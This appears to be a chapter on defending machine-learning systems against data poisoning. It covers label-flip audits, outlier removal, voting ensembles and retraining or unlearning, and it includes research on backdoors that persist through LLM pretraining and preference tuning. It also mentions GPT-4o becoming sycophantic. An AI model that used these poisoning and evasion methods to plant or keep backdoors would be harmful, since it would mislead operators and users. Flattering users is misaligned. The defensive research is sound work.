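One audit compares each picture's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours. It finds these neighbours using features, the lists of numbers a model converts pictures into. Many earlier defenses take features from a model trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam changed only the features and kept the pictures, labels and test the same. The table shows the results for dogs relabelled as cats, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

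| Source of the features | AUC of the neighbour test |
|---|---|
| The classifier trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public model that never received the labels | 0.967 |
| The same classifier trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, since an operator who had the correct labels wouldn't need an audit. It shows that the classifier's own features work very well for the audit until the classifier trains on false labels. Training on them moves the relabelled dogs in among the cats, where their neighbours have the same label.

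Dey and Islam's best audit on the DINOv2 features averages the features of each class's pictures, leaving out the 20% that fit worst. It then deletes pictures that fit another class's average much better than their own class's. They compared this audit with SPECTRE, which Jha and colleagues had recommended against FLIP. SPECTRE uses features from the poisoned model to look for unusual groups within each class.

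| False labels | Defense | Pictures deleted | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks to deer | Class-average audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs to cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs to cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs to cats | Class-average audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

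On trucks, both defenses stopped the attack, but SPECTRE deleted 20% of the data and the audit only 6%. The audit did less well on pairs of classes that look alike. The attack still succeeded about 24% of the time for dogs relabelled as cats, cats as dogs and cars as trucks. Some of this is ordinary confusion, since even a classifier trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats.

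The comparison with SPECTRE is fair for an operator who doesn't know which class the attacker chose. If SPECTRE searched only the pictures labelled "cat", it would be roughly as efficient as the audit on that pair. Computing the DINOv2 features for the audit takes about 8% as long as training the classifier once, while SPECTRE needs a full training run before it can start.

A higher detection score didn't always mean a safer model. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUC than the class-average audit for detecting dogs relabelled as cats (0.959 against 0.951). But when each method deleted 2,728 pictures, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the audit.

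This can happen because AUC measures the whole ranking, while deletion uses only the top of it. Suppose an audit ranks 2,728 correctly labelled pictures as most suspicious, followed by all 1,500 false labels and then everything else. Its AUC is high, at 0.94, but deleting the top 2,728 pictures removes no false labels. The only reliable way to compare audits is to delete the pictures each one ranks as most suspicious, retrain the classifier and measure the attack again.

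### An attacker who knows the audit

The class-average audit performed best until Dey and Islam let the attacker design flips to evade it. It then found only 1.4% of the false labels on dogs relabelled as cats, while the cruder neighbour test found 58.5% of the same labels. With 20 neighbours, the neighbour test has only 21 possible scores, and an attacker who targeted it instead could find only five flips that stayed below the chosen limit, compared with 579 for the class-average audit.

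Switching audits didn't solve the problem, though. When the attacker had targeted the class-average audit, one audit caught 45.0% of the false labels and the other 28.4%. But after deletion and retraining, attack success differed by only about two percentage points, so neither model was clearly safer. When the attacker had targeted the neighbour test, switching to the class-average audit made the result slightly worse.

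Evading the audit weakened the attack, as in the earlier tests of natural-looking labels. Deleting data lowered the attack's success by only 4 to 5 points, to 24% at most, so it must have been below 30% before any deletion, compared with 94.7% when the attacker didn't need to hide. The audit therefore still limited an attacker it could hardly detect. A stronger attacker could probably do better, since this one only chose different pictures to relabel and didn't repeat FLIP's full optimisation with the audit in mind.

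All these results come from one dataset, one type of network and one trigger. DINOv2 also learned from web pictures that resemble those in CIFAR-10. On medical scans or satellite images, it might not place similar items close together, and the audit might fail. An operator auditing users' votes on mail would need a comparable model, such as a language model that had never learned from those votes.

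### The cost of treating unusual data as suspicious

Outlier removal discards data that looks too different from clean data. Koh and colleagues give a sensible argument for this defense before attacking it. Poisoned data that looks just like clean data shouldn't change the model much, so an attacker has to send something different. The Enron result shows that the difference can be small enough to get past the filter. Even if all poisoned data looked unusual, the filter could still discard mostly honest data.

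Suppose 96% of an office's legitimate mail is in English and 4% is in Welsh. A detector assigns each message a 0 for English or a 1 for Welsh, then measures how far that number is from the average of 0.04. Every English message is 0.04 away and every Welsh one is 0.96 away. If the operators discard the most distant 5%, they remove all the Welsh mail, and the filter learns nothing about legitimate mail in Welsh. The detector also rates an attacker's English messages as more normal than any legitimate Welsh message.

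Real detectors use thousands of features, so the effect is rarely this stark, but any small and different group is at risk. Overall accuracy may not reveal the loss. In Dey and Islam's tests, accuracy rose after deletion, even though catching 90% of the false labels on dogs meant deleting 2,082 correctly labelled pictures. These were presumably pictures, such as those of unusual breeds, that looked more like another class. If the classifier became worse at recognising those breeds, its average accuracy over ten classes would hardly change.

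Like poisoned data, new trends start out small and different from the rest. If a new kind of legitimate mail is further from the average than anything else, a filter that discards the furthest 5% learns nothing from it until it exceeds 5% of all mail. At 6%, the filter still learns from only about a sixth of it. A neighbour test is less likely to discard a new trend, because people who take up something new produce similar data. But Koh and colleagues' attacks passed the neighbour test for the same reason, so an operator who relaxes the rules for clusters admits such attacks along with new trends.

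Tests that measure a contribution's effect on the model are less likely to discard legitimate data from minorities. Reject On Negative Impact discards a message only if training on it makes the filter worse at classifying the test messages, and one Welsh message is unlikely to change how the filter classifies English mail. However, if the test messages contain no Welsh, the test can't detect an attack on Welsh mail. An operator who wants to protect a small group needs enough of that group's data in the test set to measure harm to the group.

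Unusual data is worth checking, but being unusual is not enough reason to delete it. The operator could ask a person to look at it, or give it less weight until more evidence arrives. Dey and Islam list down-weighting and relabelling as untested alternatives to deletion. Both would let the model learn something from honest outliers, though down-weighting would also let poisoned data keep some of its influence.

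### Letting separate models vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) train separate models that vote on the answer, as in temporal aggregation, but they assign each item to a model by a hash of its content instead of its date. Each added item can therefore affect only one model, and the method doesn't need to identify which items are suspicious.

Suppose 50 models vote on a message, and 35 call it spam while 15 call it legitimate. Each poisoned item can change at most one vote. Nine items could reduce the lead to 26 against 24, but spam would still win. Ten could produce a tie. In general, the number of added or removed items that can't change the answer is at least

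(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1) / 2

rounded down. The operator can calculate this from the votes alone, without finding the poison or knowing what the attacker wants. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes one item and adds another. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool the models without poisoning.

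The drawback is that each model gets only a fraction of the data. The table shows how many changes the method could provably withstand for at least half of the test pictures. The label-only version assumes that the pictures themselves are trustworthy, so every model can learn features from all of them but takes labels only from its own part of the data.

| Pictures | What the attacker can change | Models | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
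|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Anything | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Traffic signs | Anything | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anything | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anything | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

More models allow a bigger lead, but only if the models stay accurate. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 left each with about 200 training pictures and worsened both accuracy and the guarantee. The label-only version is much more practical, but its guarantee covers 392 flipped labels, fewer than the 500 with which FLIP reached 87% success. This comparison is rough because the guarantee applies to half of the ordinary test pictures.

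Hong and colleagues say that such guarantees have proved effective only on toy datasets and take too much computing. Levine and Feizi did test CIFAR-10, but their method withstood nine changes among 50,000 pictures at 70% accuracy, which mostly supports the criticism. Training time is less of a problem, because each model is trained on so little data that all 50 took about 75 minutes of graphics processor time. The operator also has to run all 50 models for every prediction, which may take more computing than training them.

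*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on the basic method by dividing the data more finely and giving each piece to several models. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting among models that learn as efficiently as possible from their data already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection. Large gains would then have to come from models that need fewer examples.

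### Splitting the data by contributor

The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that voting assumes poisoned items are few compared with the whole dataset. One busy account can break that assumption. If an account supplies 50 items and a hash distributes them among 50 models, they reach about 32 models on average, but a lead of 35 to 15 can withstand only nine poisoned models.

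The operator can avoid this by assigning all of a contributor's items to the same model. The proof still works if the hash depends on the account instead of the item. Nine accounts then can't overturn a vote of 35 to 15, even if each supplies thousands of items. For scraped pages, the operator could split by website, although that would put every Wikipedia editor's contributions into one part.

Splitting the data by contributor doesn't stop an attacker with ten or more accounts in different parts, so the operator still needs to make accounts hard to get. Very active contributors can also make the parts unequal, and capping each account's contributions would help prevent this.

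The guarantee also limits the influence of honest contributors. If only nine people at a company write in Welsh, at most nine of the 50 models receive any of their mail. The other 41 models can outvote those nine on every Welsh message, even if the nine are right.

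## Retraining on verified clean data: what it repairs and what it cannot

Screening lets some poison through, so an operator also needs a way to repair a model that has learned from it. The usual advice is to retrain on verified clean data, meaning examples for which someone the operator trusts has checked the content, label and source. Training a new model from scratch on such data removes the attacker's influence. But the data is hard to verify, and there is often too little of it to replace the original training data. Repairs that start from the poisoned model take less work but often leave the attack in place.

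### Four repairs that people call retraining

| Repair | What the operator needs | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model from scratch on verified data alone | Enough verified data for the whole task | Poison that the checkers missed |
| Train the poisoned model further on clean data | Some clean data | Anything the clean data doesn't contradict, such as a backdoor |
| Make the model unlearn the known poison | A list of poisoned items | The effects of unlisted items, and often of listed ones |
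| Restore an older model | A copy saved before the attack | Poison in the stored data, which the next training run will learn again |

Machine unlearning means updating a trained model so that it behaves as if certain items had never been in its training data. Researchers developed it mainly to handle requests from people who want a company to delete their personal data.

Restoring an older model is the quickest repair, and OpenAI did this when GPT-4o became sycophantic. But the operator loses everything the model has learned since then. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a way to avoid this loss. The operator goes back to the last copy saved before the attack and repeats the rest of the training with clean data, which produces a model equivalent to one that was never attacked. This requires knowing when the attack began, which is hard to determine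 if the attacker started slowly.

### The argument for starting again

A model learns only from its training data, so a new model trained on clean data alone can't have learned anything from an attacker. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) calls this the gold standard for judging other defenses, while warning that it is expensive and often impractical. As a cure for poisoning, it depends on five premises:

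1. The operator can recognise clean data.
2. There is enough of it, and it is current.
3. Retraining removes the poison's influence.
4. Nothing else carries the poison into the new model.
5. The attacker can't do the same thing again.

### Looking for poison in a random sample

An operator who can't check everything might check 1,000 random items. If 0.1% of the data is poisoned, the chance that the sample contains no poison is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

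| Poisoning rate | Chance that 1,000 random items include no poison | Items to check for a 95% chance of including some |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 99% | About 300,000 |

A sample with no poison in it would work as a clean set, but the operator can't distinguish it from one containing poison that nobody recognised.

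Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured how often people recognise poison. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with 10% poison from a different attack, and recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Each inspector checked one set, with three inspectors per set. Across the study, inspectors wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. The last column below gives an estimate, based on that figure, of how much poison would be left in a set after removing everything flagged.

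| What the attacker changed | Poison the inspectors missed | Poison left in the set, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Pictures and labels | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Pictures only | Over 86% | About 9.5% |

Inspection worked fairly well against false labels but was nearly useless against clean-label poison. Flagging 10% of the pictures at random would miss 90% of the poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, inspectors as inaccurate as those in the study would recognise no clean-label poison in 87% of random samples of 1,000 items, and would wrongly flag about 90 clean items per sample. However, CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how well people would do with larger ones.

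Automated methods were unreliable too. Zeng and colleagues used five of them to pick the 1,000 cleanest-looking pictures from a poisoned CIFAR-10, 100 for each class. Several did worse than random choice against some attacks. In the worst case, one method picked only poisoned pictures for the attacked class, where a random choice would have been 90% clean. That method selects pictures close to a typical example, which it reconstructs from a model trained on the poisoned data, so the poison had presumably shaped the example too.

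### How clean a clean set has to be

Many defenses need only a small set of clean data, which they use to find poisoned data or repair the model. Zeng and colleagues tested five of these defenses with some poisoned data in that set.

| Defense | Measure | With a pure set | With poison in the set | Poisoned items in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Poisoned pictures found | 99.95% | 3.1% | 1 of 100 |
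| MNTD | Telling poisoned models from clean ones (50% is guessing) | 99.9% | 62.8% | 10 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% | 30 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU | Attack success after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% | 8 of 1,000 |
| MW-Net | Accuracy after training on false labels | 91.2% | 81.8% | 20 of 100 |

In these results, only I-BAU deteriorated dramatically with less than 1% poison in the clean set, although the claim in the paper's abstract covers the defenses in general. MW-Net, which handles false labels, still improved on the undefended accuracy of 70% when a fifth of its clean set was wrong. But the two backdoor repairs failed at impurity levels close to what the inspectors left behind, so a set checked only by people isn't safe to use with them.

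Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does badly on the other. Poisoned items differ from clean ones in content or label, so the split with the worst result should put most of the poison on one side. The method assumes that most of the data is clean. It selected sets that were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks, but it relies on how existing attacks change the data, and attackers who knew about earlier screening methods found ways around them.

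### Cleaning from 22 verified examples

A careful inspection turns up poisoned examples as well as clean ones, and most defenses throw the poisoned ones away. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use both. On CIFAR-10, their method starts from 22 verified pictures, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on a different set of pictures, measures how similar each remaining picture is to these 22. Each verified picture gets a weight of

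e^(τ × similarity)

where τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The score of a remaining picture is the share of the total weight that belongs to the two poisoned examples, and the operator deletes the picture if this share is at least one half. With 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones, a poisoned example needs on average ten times the weight of a clean one to reach that threshold.

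SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures in tests against three clean-label attacks, each designed to get one picture misclassified. It deleted no more than 2% of the training set, but between a third and a half of the deleted pictures were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15–100% of trials without a defense and in 0–5% with SAGE. Each setting had only 20 trials, so 5% is a single success.

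SAGE did less well against backdoors. It cut the success rate of one, Narcissus, from 91% to 13%, but cut that of another, Wicked-Blended, only from 94% to 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found about half of the poison, which was still enough to cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The 22 examples are quick to check but may be slow to find. One percent of the pictures in the CIFAR-10 tests were poisoned, so an operator who recognised every poisoned picture would have to check about 200 random pictures to find two. Inspectors who recognised only 14% of them, as in the Meta-Sift study, would have to check about 1,400 and would wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. Han and colleagues point out that forensic work after an incident also produces confirmed examples, and this seems the more likely source.

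The SAGE experiments didn't test what happens if one of the supposedly clean examples is poisoned, or if the attacker makes the poisoned pictures less alike. Making them less alike would undermine the whole approach, because SAGE finds poison by its resemblance to known poison. The experiments also covered only ordinary photographs, so they give little guidance on email or ratings.

### When the operator finds only part of the poison

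A common shortcut is to delete the known poison and retrain from scratch on everything else, without verifying that the remaining data is clean.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested the shortcut on picture classifiers. In the backdoor test, the attacker stamped a small white patch on 1% of the pictures and changed their labels. Deleting 80% of these pictures and retraining did not remove the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, that left about 100 poisoned pictures of the original 50,000. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) similarly concludes that retraining on the remaining data is no longer the gold standard if some poison remains.

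One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did better than retraining in this situation. It weakens the weights that matter most for the known poison, and it removed the backdoor when the operator had identified only 10% of the poisoned pictures. It may work because all the poisoned pictures share one patch, so the weights that respond to a few of them respond to the rest. But SSD lowered overall accuracy, and it failed completely in a label-only test where the attacker swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs.

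*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) instead assumes that some poison will remain in the data. It adds temporary parameters to the model, steers the poison's effect into them during repair, and then removes those parameters.

### Too little data, or too old

Verification time grows with the size of the dataset. At ten seconds per message, one person could check 10,000 messages in about 28 hours, but checking the 100 million messages used to train Kaspersky's quarantine model would take that person about 140 working years. Ten seconds is also optimistic for clean-label poison, which the inspectors missed even when they knew to look for it.

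Some data cannot be fully verified. Only the customer can confirm a rating, so verifying a recommender's data means verifying only its sources. The fans who rearranged their own playlists would pass that check.

A small verified set also covers rare cases badly. Suppose a supplier sends one in every 5,000 of a firm's legitimate messages. A random sample of 1,000 legitimate messages has an 82% chance of containing none from that supplier. Replacing the poisoned data with a sample that misses the supplier removes the attack, but probably also everything the filter had learned about the supplier. Picking examples from each sender or subject helps. Han and colleagues found a similar benefit with SAGE, which wrongly deleted about 200 clean pictures when its clean examples covered all the classes evenly, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn at random.

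Verified data also goes out of date while it is being checked. If checking takes three months, the newest spam in the set is three months old when the filter goes live. As with the HuffPost headlines, the loss depends on how quickly the subject changes. Operators of fast-changing systems may have to choose between a clean filter that misses this month's spam and a current one that might be poisoned.

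### Why further training can leave a backdoor alone

Once an operator has good clean data, the obvious way to save money is to keep the poisoned model and train it on that data for a while. A very simple classifier shows why this may not work. Suppose it scores a message as

*a* × (suspicious words) + *b* × (trigger)

where the trigger value is 1 if the attacker's trigger appears and 0 if it doesn't. Poisoning has made *b* strongly negative, so any message with the trigger looks legitimate. Each training step changes *b* by an amount proportional to

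(error on the message) × (trigger value)

In clean data, the trigger value is always 0, so *b* keeps the value the attacker gave it. In a real neural network, the backdoor shares weights with the rest of what the network has learned, so clean training may weaken it as a side effect.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this on language models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens used for pretraining, then turned each model into a chatbot using clean example conversations followed by DPO, the preference-tuning method described earlier. Developers use this later training to make models helpful rather than to remove poison, but it still shows how much of the poison's effect clean data removes.

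| What the attacker wanted | Needs a trigger? | Result after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the private text in a prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Favouring one product, or a false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

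The failure of the last attack is not evidence that clean training works, because Zhang and colleagues found that the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, even before the later training. The bias result may not carry over to free text. The researchers measured which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability, and malicious chatbot votes also had a much larger effect on tests with fixed options than on free text.

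The gibberish attack, the only one tested at lower rates, still persisted with 0.001% of the tokens poisoned. This partly answers a question about later training that the 250-document study left open. But 0.001% of 100 billion tokens is a million tokens, more than twice as many as in those 250 documents. The models also saw only about 5% of the text that models of this design see in a full training run, and a company's later training may be much more extensive than training on the two public datasets used here.

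### Telling a model to forget

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods, which can work on the poison directly. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned items and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None matched retraining without the poison across the attacks and models tested.

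The next table shows a case in which an attacker altered 750 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, without changing their labels, to make the classifier worse overall.

| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Further training on the remaining clean pictures | 87.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" model from the poisoned one | 85.5% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 49.9% |
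| Gradient ascent on the poison | 10.0% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's errors on the poisoned items. Here it left the classifier guessing among ten classes. Training on the clean pictures instead recovered most of the lost accuracy. This makes sense because an attack that damages everything causes errors on clean pictures, which training corrects. The same repair typically failed when the attacker wanted one particular picture misclassified, because that mistake didn't appear on any of the clean pictures.

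Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. Poison moves a model further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a small amount of computation can't move it back. Poison also moves the model almost at right angles to the direction in which clean data pushes it, like *b* in the simple classifier. They checked these explanations only on linear and logistic regression, so the reasons for failure in a full neural network are less certain than the failure itself.

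They also found that a standard audit can miss the problem. The audit tests whether the model still fits the deleted items suspiciously well, and most unlearning methods did well on it. The researchers then added harmless random noise to some training pictures and recorded it. After unlearning, the model's response to small changes in those pictures still correlated with the recorded noise, so the deleted pictures had left a trace.

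Later work mostly supports this pessimism. *MUBox* (2025) found that attempts to remove known poison varied significantly in success, depending on the attack and its setting. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". It considers Pawelczyk and colleagues' test especially informative because the test checks the model's behaviour. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned and retrained models can remain distinguishable even when all the data was clean.

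*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) is more optimistic. It uses gradient ascent in small steps on models that summarise text, and takes 30–40 minutes on one graphics processor to unlearn about 1,000 detected items. Every ten steps, it measures summary quality on 500 clean examples and returns to the previous saved copy if quality has dropped by more than 5%. This would have prevented a collapse like the one in the table. But the check doesn't show whether the poison is gone, because it measures only the quality of ordinary summaries.

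Unlearning also gives attackers a new target. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that users could submit data designed to make its later removal slow and computationally intensive.

### Poison in labels and logs

A new model can still inherit an attack from data that the old model helped to produce. In the earlier distillation experiment, for example, a teacher's labels passed a backdoor to its student. A chatbot developer who deletes malicious votes but keeps the reward model trained on them has the same problem. So does anyone who uses the poisoned model to decide which data looks clean.

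A spam filter can mislabel its own training data through its mail log. In the earlier office example, an attacker turned the project name "Heron" into a sign of spam. Suppose 100 genuine Heron messages arrive over the next month and the filter blocks 90. Users rescue nine of them, and the system stores the other 81 as spam because nobody objected. The operator then deletes all 101 attack messages and retrains. "Heron" now appears in 81 of 5,081 spam messages and 29 of 5,019 legitimate ones, which gives it a raw score of 0.73, so the filter still treats the word as evidence of spam.

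In a recommender, the data collected while the model was poisoned may be genuine and still skew retraining. Suppose a cookbook has 20 real purchases, and an attacker adds 50 fake ones. The poisoned recommender shows the book to 10,000 more people, and 2% of them buy it. Deleting the fake purchases leaves 220 real ones, 11 times as many as before the attack. The extra 200 came from real customers who wanted the book, so they would pass any check of content, label or source. The operator could correct for this by comparing purchases with the number of times the recommender showed the book. If people buy similar books at the same rate when they see them, the 200 purchases reflect exposure, not unusual popularity.

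An operator therefore has to trace both what the attacker sent and what the poisoned model affected while it was running. For a spam filter, that could mean relabelling every message it blocked during the attack. This takes a lot of work, but it is a better use of a checker's time than relabelling a random sample.

### When collection resumes

Retraining doesn't change who can contribute training data. If the office goes back to training on all incoming mail, another 101 dictionary messages will do the same damage.

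A small clean set can make the next attack easier. Suppose the office replaces its 10,000 messages with 1,000 verified ones, half of them spam, and "Heron" appears in one of the 500 legitimate messages. Ten attack messages are now enough to raise the word's score from 0 to 0.91, a result that previously took 101. Checking 1,000 messages at ten seconds each takes nearly three hours, but the attacker can send ten in almost no time after every repair.

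The operator has to change how data gets in before collecting more, for example by limiting each account's votes or checking hashes of scraped pictures. If the operator can't keep poisoned data out, the verified data is more useful for limiting the effect of untrusted data than for replacing it.

### Getting more from a small trusted set

Theory suggests that a little trusted data can help a lot if the operator also keeps the untrusted data. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant showed that even if only 30% of the data is honest, an algorithm can return a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The list can be short because only a few separate groups can be as large as the honest one, an idea they extended from their work on dishonest crowd workers. The operator can then use trusted examples to choose between the candidates.

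Choosing a model from the list takes far less data than training one. Suppose the list contains two spam filters, one that classifies 90% of honest mail correctly and one that classifies 70% correctly, with independent errors. Testing both on 50 trusted messages would identify the better one about 99% of the time, but 50 messages would be far too few to train a filter. The proofs cover problems such as estimating an average or fitting a simple classifier, not neural networks. Like the limits on false labels, they apply to ordinary examples, so they don't rule out a backdoor.

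MW-Net applies a related idea to neural networks, adjusting how much each untrusted example counts so that the resulting model does well on the trusted set. In the Meta-Sift tests, where 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomly wrong, 100 trusted pictures raised accuracy from 70% to 91%. Random errors are easier to correct than an attacker's chosen ones, so this is probably close to the best case.

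The operator can also use the verified data only for testing. If a filter's true error rate is 3%, a test on 1,000 verified messages will usually measure it to within about one percentage point, which is precise enough to reveal serious general damage. Contamination also does less harm to a test than to the defenses that depend on a clean set. One poisoned picture among 100 ruined the Frequency Detector, but one wrong label in a test of 100 items changes the measured accuracy by at most one point.

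An operator who knows the attacker's trigger or target can also test for it and compare repairs before choosing one. Restoring last month's model might work as well as a full retraining. But testing ordinary inputs won't reveal an unknown trigger. Zhang and colleagues poisoned models to produce gibberish when a trigger appeared, and without the trigger these models were indistinguishable from unpoisoned ones. The researchers suggest that developers plant their own harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates, then check which remain after training.
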